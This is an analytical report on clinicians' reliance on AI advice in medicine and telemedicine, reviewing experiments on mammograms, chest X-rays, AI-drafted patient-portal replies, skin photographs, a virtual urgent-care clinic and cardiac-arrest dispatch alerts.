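Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments in 2023. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

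Very experienced radiologists chose the right BI-RADS category for 82.3 per cent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but for only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. These drops are large, but they compare right advice with wrong advice, so they have the same ambiguity as the Lahore gap. Choosing the wrong category also does not necessarily mean missing a cancer, because neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same care.

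In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether clinicians respond differently to advice when told it comes from an AI. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases.

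Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but this belief did not significantly affect how often they reached the right diagnosis. Their accuracy depended on whether the advice was right. Sánchez describes another experiment with a similar result, in which the same wrong advice was about as harmful whether physicians attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So labeling a drafted reply "AI-generated" might lower clinicians' opinion of it without helping them find its mistakes.

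Among the radiologists, 28 per cent misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong, 28 per cent diagnosed both correctly, and 44 per cent got one right and one wrong. About half of their diagnoses in these cases were therefore wrong, compared with about 62 per cent for the other physicians. Some of these doctors would have made the same mistake without the advice, and a wrong diagnosis was not always the one suggested.

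Gaube and colleagues call physicians who got both cases wrong "susceptible" and conclude that individuals vary widely, but two cases are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50 per cent chance of getting each case wrong, 25 per cent would get both wrong and 25 per cent both right, which is close to what happened. A remote service that used such a short test to choose clinicians for extra supervision would mostly be choosing them by chance.

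In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The specialists followed the AI across the 25 per cent threshold 67 times. These were the changes that mattered most for the DNA test, and they corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. When the specialists had no time limit, their average distance from the true percentage still fell from 13.6 points without AI to 11.7 with it.

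Rosbach and colleagues also found anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the information one sees first. In a statistical model of the specialists' final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved about 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The general practitioners' task is closer to most telemedicine than assessing tissue images is.

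### Do experiments exaggerate the problem?

Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the radiologists' decisions could not affect patients. The objection applies at least as strongly to the Lahore trial, where half of one group's recommendations were wrong. Clinicians who use a good system every day work in very different conditions, so a remote clinic can't use these experiments to estimate how many of its own decisions are wrong because of AI.

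However, systems in clinical use aren't always accurate. Sánchez also describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Rosbach and colleagues attribute their model's errors partly to differences between its training images and the new ones. A remote service could have the same problem if it applied an AI trained on clinic photographs to pictures that patients take at home.

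When an AI system is accurate, its rare errors may be harder to catch. A clinician who has seen the AI succeed 200 times has less reason to check the next case than one who has just seen it fail, and less idea of what its mistakes look like. If so, experiments with many AI errors underestimate how often clinicians would accept a given piece of wrong advice from an accurate system.

A more accurate AI could still lead to much less harm overall. If an AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 consultations and clinicians follow it in half of those, the result is 150 wrong decisions. If a better AI is wrong in 20, the result is at most 20, even if clinicians catch none of the errors. A clinic should prefer the better AI but expect its clinicians to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

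There is little evidence on whether error frequency actually has this effect. The available experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong:

| Task | Wrong advice | How often participants went wrong on it |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's simulated flying task (students) | 6 wrong instructions in 100 events, plus 6 events with no announcement | 65% of the wrong instructions |
| Chest X-rays | 2 of 8 cases | About 50% for radiologists, 62% for other physicians |
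| Mammograms | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 with right advice | About 55% for very experienced radiologists, 80% for inexperienced ones |

The students received wrong instructions least often and followed them at a rate similar to the doctors', but the tasks and participants differed too much for a fair comparison. To isolate the effect of the AI's error rate, researchers would have to give similar clinicians the same cases and vary only that rate, which none of these experiments did.

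In an experiment reported in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* (2023), the order in which physicians saw right and wrong diagnostic suggestions did not affect whether they accepted later ones. This is some evidence against the idea that a run of good advice makes physicians careless, but a short experiment can't reproduce months of work with a system that is nearly always right.

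Testing clinicians without real patients could bias the results in either direction. Participants have less at stake, and Rosbach and colleagues suspect that leaving out patients' clinical background may have made their specialists less diligent. But people who know that researchers are assessing them may check more carefully than they would when busy at work. Gaube and colleagues point out that some participants in their online test got every case right, including those with wrong advice, so the format did not prevent careful work.

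Seeded errors may also differ from real ones. The Lahore researchers chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Berger and colleagues' data suggest that real AI errors often occur in cases that people find hard too, and a clinician may have no good way to identify those errors. The Lahore result could be too optimistic for such cases.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience seems to reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it. In the mammography experiment, accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists and by about 60 among inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

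The chest X-ray results are less consistent. Radiologists did better than other physicians when the advice was wrong, and those with more years of experience were more accurate overall. But no characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible to wrong advice. Each person saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship.

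Skill at the particular task may protect clinicians from following wrong AI advice more than years in medicine do. If so, even an experienced family doctor assessing a photograph of a mole would be more likely than a dermatologist to follow wrong advice. This matters for telemedicine because generalists working remotely often make judgements that a specialist might make in a hospital.

Rosbach and colleagues sorted their specialists into four bands by years of experience and measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, so specialists with more than 15 years of experience relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five. Only two of the 28 specialists had under five years, which makes the estimate for beginners uncertain. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced specialists may neglect advice that would have helped them.

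Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have relied too much on AI. Gaube and colleagues found that physicians were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, which suggests that some had doubts they could have acted on. But in the pathology experiment, specialists who felt more confident in an AI-assisted estimate had also relied more on the AI. A service that asked for a second opinion only when its clinicians felt unsure would miss cases where wrong AI advice had made them confident.

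### Time pressure and workload

In an editorial that AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues predicted that time pressure would make errors from automation bias worse. The experimental results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a ten-second countdown on half of their images. The specialists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 judgements in each condition.

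The errors did seem more serious under time pressure. In those 19 cases, the specialists' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a more severe form of automation bias. But the errors were few and varied greatly in size, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the countdown made specialists rely on the AI more. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Relying more on the AI under time pressure may therefore have improved more estimates than it worsened, although it would be dangerous with a less accurate AI.

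Earlier research outside medicine also conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In studies of anchoring, time limits strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance with an AI, but made no significant difference when they judged consumer prices. The effect of time pressure probably depends on the task, so a result from tissue images may not hold for a queue of patients' messages.

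Workload is separate from the time allowed for one case. Older human factors research linked automation bias mainly to people doing several tasks at once, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs in people with a single task. One possible reason is that the advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as checking becomes harder. In remote care, checking may mean phoning a patient who doesn't answer, so even a clinician with a light workload might accept advice that a doctor in a clinic would quickly test by examining the patient.

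A countdown also imitates a busy clinic poorly, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians with 60 messages to answer can spend ten minutes on a worrying one and hurry through the repeat prescriptions, but a fixed limit on every case prevents this. Part of the risk in a clinic is that they choose the wrong messages to hurry through, and an AI label of "routine" may influence that choice before they have read the message.

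## Do clinicians catch AI errors in messages and photographs?

Clinicians miss many AI errors when they review messages and photographs, but the share they miss depends heavily on the task. In a simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, primary care physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. In an online experiment with photographs of skin disease, physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion, although general practitioners in a smaller survey did so about half the time. None of the three studies involved live patients, but all imitated remote work that a clinician reads and answers later, so applying their results to telemedicine requires less extrapolation than applying those of the hospital experiments.

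### Seeded errors in drafted replies

Many patients can now message their clinic through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that message volume rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and that the extra messages often push clinicians' work into the evening. Some health systems therefore use an LLM to draft replies. The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and can edit it or write a reply from scratch.

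In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the reply.

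Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

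Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Depending on the draft, 35 to 45 per cent of physicians sent the faulty reply unedited.

Some physicians edited a faulty draft but missed its error. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else and left the error in place. Counting edits would therefore overstate how many physicians reviewed the drafts carefully.

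After the task, 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 per cent that they were safe to use. Since only one physician had corrected every error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a patient a faulty reply. They may have meant that the drafts were safe as long as a physician checked them, but in that case they overestimated how well they checked.

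All the physicians saw drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. That number probably differs between the four errors. A physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make the AI's spelling mistake, but might well give the outdated vaccination advice from memory. The two urgent cases matter most, and some physicians might have missed those too, particularly at the end of a long list of messages. The strict over-reliance rate could therefore be well below two-thirds. The simulation was also small, and a different set of four errors might have produced a very different figure.

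Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, though 18 messages gave them little time to become complacent. They may also have been disinclined to check from the start. Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suggesting that overextended physicians may eagerly adopt any technology "promising a reprieve".

### Why low use of drafts is weak reassurance

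Clinicians who have AI drafting tools at work often ignore them. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, seven of them in live medical-record systems, all using GPT-4 inside software from Epic, a large supplier of such systems. In three of these deployments, clinicians started from the AI's draft in only 12, 17.5 and 20 per cent of cases. The 17.5 per cent rate rose to 35.8 per cent in a follow-up that also included nurses, but clinicians used just 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also report that use was low and nearly all drafts needed editing.

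Low use of AI drafts is evidence of careful checking only if clinicians reject drafts because they are wrong, so it does not by itself show that clinicians in real clinics are more careful than Biro's physicians were. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a dangerous error, and clinicians use 200. The clinic would report 20 per cent use however many dangerous drafts were among the 200. Clinicians would use none of the 50 if they spotted every dangerous draft, about ten if they chose drafts without noticing the errors, and possibly all 50 if the dangerous drafts happened to be unusually fluent.

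Clinicians have many reasons unrelated to safety for discarding a draft. In a deployment that Garcia and colleagues studied, clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' review, every study that compared length found the AI's replies considerably longer than human ones. In the deployment with 17.5 per cent use, Afshar and colleagues rewrote the AI's instructions. The drafts then received fewer "thumbs down" ratings, but clinicians did not use them more often. How often clinicians use the drafts therefore seems to be a poor measure of what they think of them, let alone of whether the drafts are right.

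There is, however, some evidence that clinicians don't choose drafts at random. Hu and colleagues describe an evaluation by Hong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with automated quality scores. But the comparison covered only 42 messages, and the scores measured features such as readability and matching keywords. A reply that tells a parent to treat diabetic ketoacidosis with fluids and rest could still score well on readability.

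Clinicians at a hospital in the Netherlands used AI drafts much more often. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 58 per cent of them from the draft. The rate ranged from 21 per cent in oncology to 100 per cent in orthopaedics, although every specialty used the same instructions for the AI.

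Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues estimate that clinicians kept more than a tenth of the AI's text in only 43 per cent of the replies they started from an AI draft. Those that kept this much made up about a quarter of all replies. Clinicians may have kept more than this suggests, because the estimate depends on how one measures overlap. By a second measure, the replies classed as keeping less than a tenth still matched their drafts on a median of 58 per cent of words, compared with 16 per cent for replies written from scratch.

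Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that the level of use and editing points to safe use. Their data don't support this, because the study did not measure whether the drafts contained errors or whether clinicians removed them. As a sensible precaution, the system required clinicians to open each draft for review before sending it. But Biro's physicians also had every draft open, so this may not be enough to ensure that clinicians catch errors.

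The time clinicians spend on replies is no more informative about whether they check the drafts. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft waited a median of 53 seconds before starting to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank page. The extra 19 seconds is roughly the time needed to read a 50-word draft, which leaves little time to check it against the record. Total time hardly differed. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians saved about 20 seconds per response in research at New York University, but they could have done so by typing less or by checking less. Hu and colleagues describe a deployment in which physicians spent longer reading and no less time replying.

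A discarded draft may also influence the reply. In the Dutch hospital's system, the clinician saw the draft before choosing whether to use it. A doctor who has just read that a child probably has a stomach virus may write a better-worded reply with the same wrong diagnosis. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which six cancer physicians' replies became more alike when they worked from AI drafts, as one would expect if the drafts shaped the content as well as the wording. This influence would be good only if the drafts were right, and the same study found that about 7 per cent of them posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts came from GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

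### What drafts leave out

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used newer models and a much larger collection of messages, about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a hospital in the United States. They used nearly all the exchanges to train models and tested the drafts on about 700 messages, some of them partly synthetic. No clinician edited a draft in the study, although Shryock (2026), in the news article *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save.

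Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing a draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's reply to the same message. A second AI checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion. Drafts from one of the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with added guidance, contained 43 per cent of what the clinicians had written, but only 20 per cent of the drafts' text matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers estimate that such drafts would reduce editing by about a quarter compared with writing the whole reply.

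When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced the estimated editing by only 24 per cent, about the same as the best AI. Competent clinicians answer the same message very differently, so the remaining editing does not mean that three-quarters of a draft is wrong. Much of the editing in live deployments could also be a matter of taste, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence of caught errors.

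The content of the drafts was more worrying. The table shows the share of replies that included each kind of content. The AI figures are averages for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, first without special guidance and then after training on examples based on what good replies contain.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI without guidance | AI after training |
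|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Clinicians often asked for more information before offering an opinion, whereas the untrained AI almost never asked and nearly always offered one. If a patient writes that her calf aches, a draft might suggest stretches for a strained muscle without asking about swelling or recent travel. Every sentence in that draft could be accurate, so a physician who checks it for false statements would find nothing to correct. To catch the problem, the physician has to think of the missing question without any cue from the draft, which looks complete.

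Training removed much of this difference, so clinics don't have to accept it. But if drafts became much more appealing and only slightly more accurate, clinicians would probably use more of them, and more errors could reach patients. In October 2026, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* compared Epic's drafts with those from two models that a hospital managed itself, using 51 messages from cancer patients. Clinicians rated the hospital's drafts higher and thought they would need less editing. The improvement was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness.

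To find out whether clinicians catch errors, a clinic has to know which drafts contain them. It could ask experts to review a sample of real drafts alongside the replies that clinicians sent, or deliberately add errors to drafts in a test system isolated from patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a system of this kind.

### Skin disease in photographs

With photographs, clinicians have done better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran an online simulation of store-and-forward dermatology using 364 images of 46 skin diseases. The participants came from 39 countries and included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians.

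Each physician looked at a photograph with no patient history and entered up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. If the AI's suggestion differed from these, the website then showed it to the physician, who could make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. The website gave the correct answer after each image.

Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of two AI systems. The first was a real image classifier that was right on 47 per cent of the images. The second was the same classifier with many of its wrong suggestions replaced by right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84 per cent. They built the second to imitate the better systems they expected in future. They told the physicians that the AI was not perfectly accurate, but did not say how accurate it was.

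The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who completed at least ten images. On the eight diseases that made up most of the images, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 36 per cent after they saw one from the weaker AI. Primary care physicians improved from 13 to 22 per cent.

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points in each group, a drop that could be due to chance. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong AI suggestion in fewer than 2 per cent of observations.

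The strict over-reliance rate is higher than this, because most physicians' initial diagnoses were already wrong. If physicians were initially right as often on these images as they were overall, a drop of 1.2 points would mean that dermatologists abandoned about 4 per cent of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice, and primary care physicians about 9 per cent. If the AI tended to be wrong on images that physicians also found hard, and they were initially right only half as often, those rates would double but still be low.

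Wrong AI suggestions had more effect when none of the physician's own diagnoses was right. Dermatologists then made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10 per cent of cases, and primary care physicians did so in 14 per cent. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, and it may make no difference if both are harmless rashes. But it could delay treatment if the physician replaces a diagnosis of a treatable infection with one of a harmless rash.

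The physicians missed far more right answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. The weaker AI was right on about 57 per cent of images of the eight main diseases, so a physician who always adopted its suggestion would have easily outperformed both groups. Even with the stronger AI, primary care physicians chose the right leading diagnosis only about 31 per cent of the time. The AI had an advantage because its developers had trained it to recognise those eight diseases, while the physicians had to consider hundreds. But the physicians could have benefited from that training by accepting the AI's suggestions more often.

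Many of them compromised by adding the AI's suggestion lower down their list. With the weaker AI, the right diagnosis appeared somewhere on the dermatologists' lists 60 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent, and on the primary care physicians' lists 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. In a real clinic this might be a good response to a single photograph, because the doctor could ask for another picture or arrange a test to distinguish between the possible diagnoses.

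### What the right answers taught physicians

Telling physicians the right answer after each image probably helped them judge the AI. Both versions of the AI made the same suggestion for 236 of the images. Dermatologists using the weaker version accepted it, as their leading diagnosis or as an addition to their list, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for those using the stronger version. For primary care physicians, the figures were 54 and 61 per cent. Since the suggestions were identical, the physicians must have been responding to how well the AI had done on other images.

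Remote clinics rarely offer this kind of feedback. A dermatologist who recommends a cream after looking at a photograph may never hear whether the rash cleared up, and if it didn't, the patient may go to someone else. Clinicians who don't learn the outcomes have to judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, so an AI that shares their mistakes looks more accurate than one that avoids them.

The feedback also makes the low over-reliance rate hard to apply to a good AI in ordinary use. The weaker AI was wrong on 53 per cent of images and the stronger one on 16 per cent, so the weaker one must have produced roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong suggestions. The physicians who saw those suggestions had repeatedly learned that their AI was unreliable. Clinicians who use a better system without finding out whether its suggestions were correct would have much less reason to distrust it.

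The AI did not help all patients equally. Before seeing its suggestions, physicians were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, yet its suggestions widened the gap for primary care physicians by about five points. Groh and colleagues think these physicians may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to tell which suggestions they can rule out. If so, an AI that is equally accurate for every patient could still lead to worse care for some, because clinicians are less able to judge its advice about them.

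### The order of the buttons

Groh and colleagues also tested the order of the buttons physicians used to respond to the AI's suggestion. For half the physicians, the top button made the suggestion their leading diagnosis, the middle one added it to their list, and the bottom one kept their own diagnoses. The other half saw the buttons in reverse order.

The order of the buttons made no significant difference to whether physicians accepted or ignored the suggestion, but it changed how they accepted it. When the "leading diagnosis" button was at the bottom, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion to their list nine points more often.

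This made their leading diagnoses less accurate, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and seven for primary care physicians. The drop for dermatologists is larger than the average shift in choices, so either dermatologists responded more strongly than other physicians or chance exaggerated the effect. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the AI was right more often than the physicians were and the layout discouraged them from fully adopting its suggestions.

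The same layout would probably have helped if the AI had usually been wrong when it disagreed with the physician, so the experiment doesn't show that either order is better in general. But it shows that the position of a button can change diagnoses by about as much as the weaker AI's advice did. A telemedicine company that moves an "accept" button during a redesign could change its clinicians' diagnoses without realising it.

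### General practitioners and suspicious moles

A smaller survey found much more over-reliance. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, asked 50 British general practitioners to assess ten skin lesions online in 2020, each from a picture and a short patient history. The doctors chose a diagnosis and a plan, such as an urgent referral, then saw a fictitious AI's assessment and could change their answers. The AI was right about eight lesions, but it classified one harmless lesion as malignant and one malignant lesion as harmless.

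Wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses from 46 to 22 per cent and correct plans from 54 to 25 per cent. The doctors made 100 judgements on the two lesions, so they must have abandoned at least 24 of their 46 correct diagnoses, a strict over-reliance rate of at least 52 per cent. For plans, which matter more to the patient, the rate is at least 54 per cent.

The survey's best-known result is that only 10 per cent of the doctors correctly rejected the AI's wrong advice. This somewhat overstates the problem, since 22 per cent of diagnoses were still right after the wrong advice. The 10 per cent are the doctors who scored above zero on an index of resistance to wrong advice, which the researchers calculated from each doctor's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. The index is a crude way to classify individuals because it is based on only two cases of wrong advice.

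The AI still improved the doctors' accuracy overall, from about 57 to 64 per cent across all ten lesions, even though its advice was wrong on two of them. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6 to 86.8 per cent on the five everyday lesions and from 37.5 to 54 per cent on three that were harder to interpret. Whether the overall gain outweighs the errors depends on how harmful they are, and one of the two errors was to call a malignant lesion harmless.

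Doctors who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were better at rejecting the wrong advice, as were those who felt more confident in dermatology. Both results fit the idea that skill at the particular task helps clinicians resist wrong advice, although very few of the 50 doctors rejected it. About three-quarters of the 50 had under five years' experience, so a service with more experienced staff might follow wrong advice less often.

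### Why the results differ so much

The doctors in both photograph studies recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that step alone can't explain why the general practitioners gave up about half of their right answers while Groh and colleagues' physicians gave up very few. Feedback is a more likely explanation. Groh and colleagues' physicians found out after every image whether the AI had been right. The general practitioners learned that some of the AI's diagnoses were wrong only from an email after the survey. Until then, the AI had usually been right and they had no way to identify its errors.

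The answer options probably mattered too. Physicians in the larger experiment could add a doubtful suggestion to their list without giving up their own leading diagnosis, whereas the general practitioners had to choose a single diagnosis and could accept the AI's suggestion only by abandoning their own. This would be easy to test by giving similar doctors the same lesions and varying only the options. If a middle option does protect clinicians from AI errors, remote services could add one cheaply, for example a button that requests a second photograph.

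Worry about over-reliance is probably less useful. *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026) surveyed 367 dermatologists and found that 47 per cent were concerned about over-reliance or loss of skill. The figure was almost the same among AI users and non-users. The survey did not test whether the worried dermatologists made better decisions.

Errors may be harder to catch in drafted replies than in AI diagnoses of photographs. In the photograph studies, the AI gave one diagnosis, which doctors could compare directly with their own. In Biro's simulation, physicians received a finished reply that might be mostly good, with nothing to mark a wrong sentence or a missing warning. They also saw the AI's answer before committing to their own. A remote service that uses AI for both tasks should therefore be more concerned about errors in its messages,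 at least until someone tests the same clinicians on both.

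## What happens in live calls and when an AI interviews the patient first?

Wrong AI advice should be easier to catch on a live call than in a written message, because the clinician can ask the patient another question, but there is little direct evidence on whether it is. Researchers who studied a real video clinic did not know whether its physicians had read the AI's advice, and staff in a randomised trial on emergency telephone calls gained little from correct alerts. When an AI interviews the patient first, its conclusions are harder to check because clinicians must compare them with a history that the AI gathered itself.

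### AI advice in a virtual urgent care clinic

Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, runs the virtual clinic Cedars-Sinai Connect with K Health, which developed the clinic's AI. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to the clinic in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

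Patients first answer an average of 25 questions in five minutes in a chat on a mobile app. The AI adapts its questions to the answers and combines them with the patient's medical record to produce a ranked list of diagnoses. It also suggests prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The physician can see all this in the record system during the video visit, but at the time of the study had to scroll down to find it.

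When the AI estimates a middling probability that the patient needs an emergency department, it withholds most of its advice and shows the physician only a suggestion to consider one. This is a form of selective prediction, a design in which the AI withholds advice that is likely to mislead. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded the visits where this happened, which were 133 of the 639 with complete records. Their results therefore leave out many of the cases in which a physician's own judgement mattered most.

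In 262 of the 461 visits (57 per cent), the physician's decisions matched the AI's on diagnosis, medicines, tests and referrals. A single extra test counted as disagreement, so the physician and the AI may have agreed on the diagnosis much more often.

Experienced physicians then rated both sets of decisions for every visit where the two sets disagreed and for a sample of the other visits. Two or three physicians rated each case, and the researchers weighted the scores to represent all 461 visits.

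| Panel's rating | AI's recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The panel most often marked physicians down for omitting tests or treating without them, and for departing from guidelines, such as by prescribing antibiotics for viral infections. It marked the AI down for sending young, healthy people with COVID-19 to an emergency department, and for missing problems visible on video, such as a fungal infection in the mouth.

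These ratings may favour the AI. The raters knew which decisions were the AI's, and they read transcripts instead of watching the video, so they could not credit a physician for seeing that a patient looked well unless someone said so aloud. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the records and carry out the ratings. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation of the results, but Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic.

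### Why the clinic's records can't show reliance

When a physician's decision matched the AI's, the records don't show whether the physician read the advice and followed it, or never scrolled down to it and reached the same answer alone.

Whether physicians saw the AI's advice matters most when the advice was wrong. The panel rated the advice inadequate or potentially harmful in about 14 per cent of visits. Physicians still made an optimal or reasonable decision in roughly 60 per cent of those visits, but in the other 40 per cent their decision was also inadequate or potentially harmful. Some of these shared failures could be due to over-reliance, but only if the physicians had seen the advice before deciding.

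The records also don't show whether physicians under-relied on the AI. In about 13 per cent of visits, the AI's advice was optimal and the physician's decision was inadequate or potentially harmful, but it is unclear whether the physicians had read the advice. If they had read and dismissed it, the clinic would need to find out why they distrusted it, whereas if they had never scrolled down to it, the clinic could just move it to the top of the screen.

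A log of who scrolled down would help but wouldn't settle the question. Physicians probably read the advice more often when they are unsure, so the visits in which they read it would also be the harder ones.

Zeltzer and colleagues believe their results are a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care, because the screen made the AI's advice easy to miss. They assume that physicians who see good advice will use it, but a Danish trial gives some reason to doubt that.

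### Correct alerts that changed little

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the dispatcher has to recognise this quickly and tell the caller how to start resuscitation. The AI updated its estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen or recorded the alert without showing it.

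The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw alerts and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so the alerts seem to have had hardly any influence.

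With alerts, dispatchers still missed 22 of 318 arrests. At the other group's rate, they would have missed about 30. The under-reliance rate was therefore roughly 22 in 30, or 73 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a small difference between the groups.

The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

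Dispatchers had an understandable reason to ignore the alerts, since about 82 per cent were false alarms. But following them can still be right if missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that heeding every alert would have caught 54 more arrests. It would also have meant about 1,500 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or roughly 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

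Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points to the tool's lack of explanations for its alerts as another possible reason for the result. The trial tested neither training nor explanations, so it can't show whether either would have helped.

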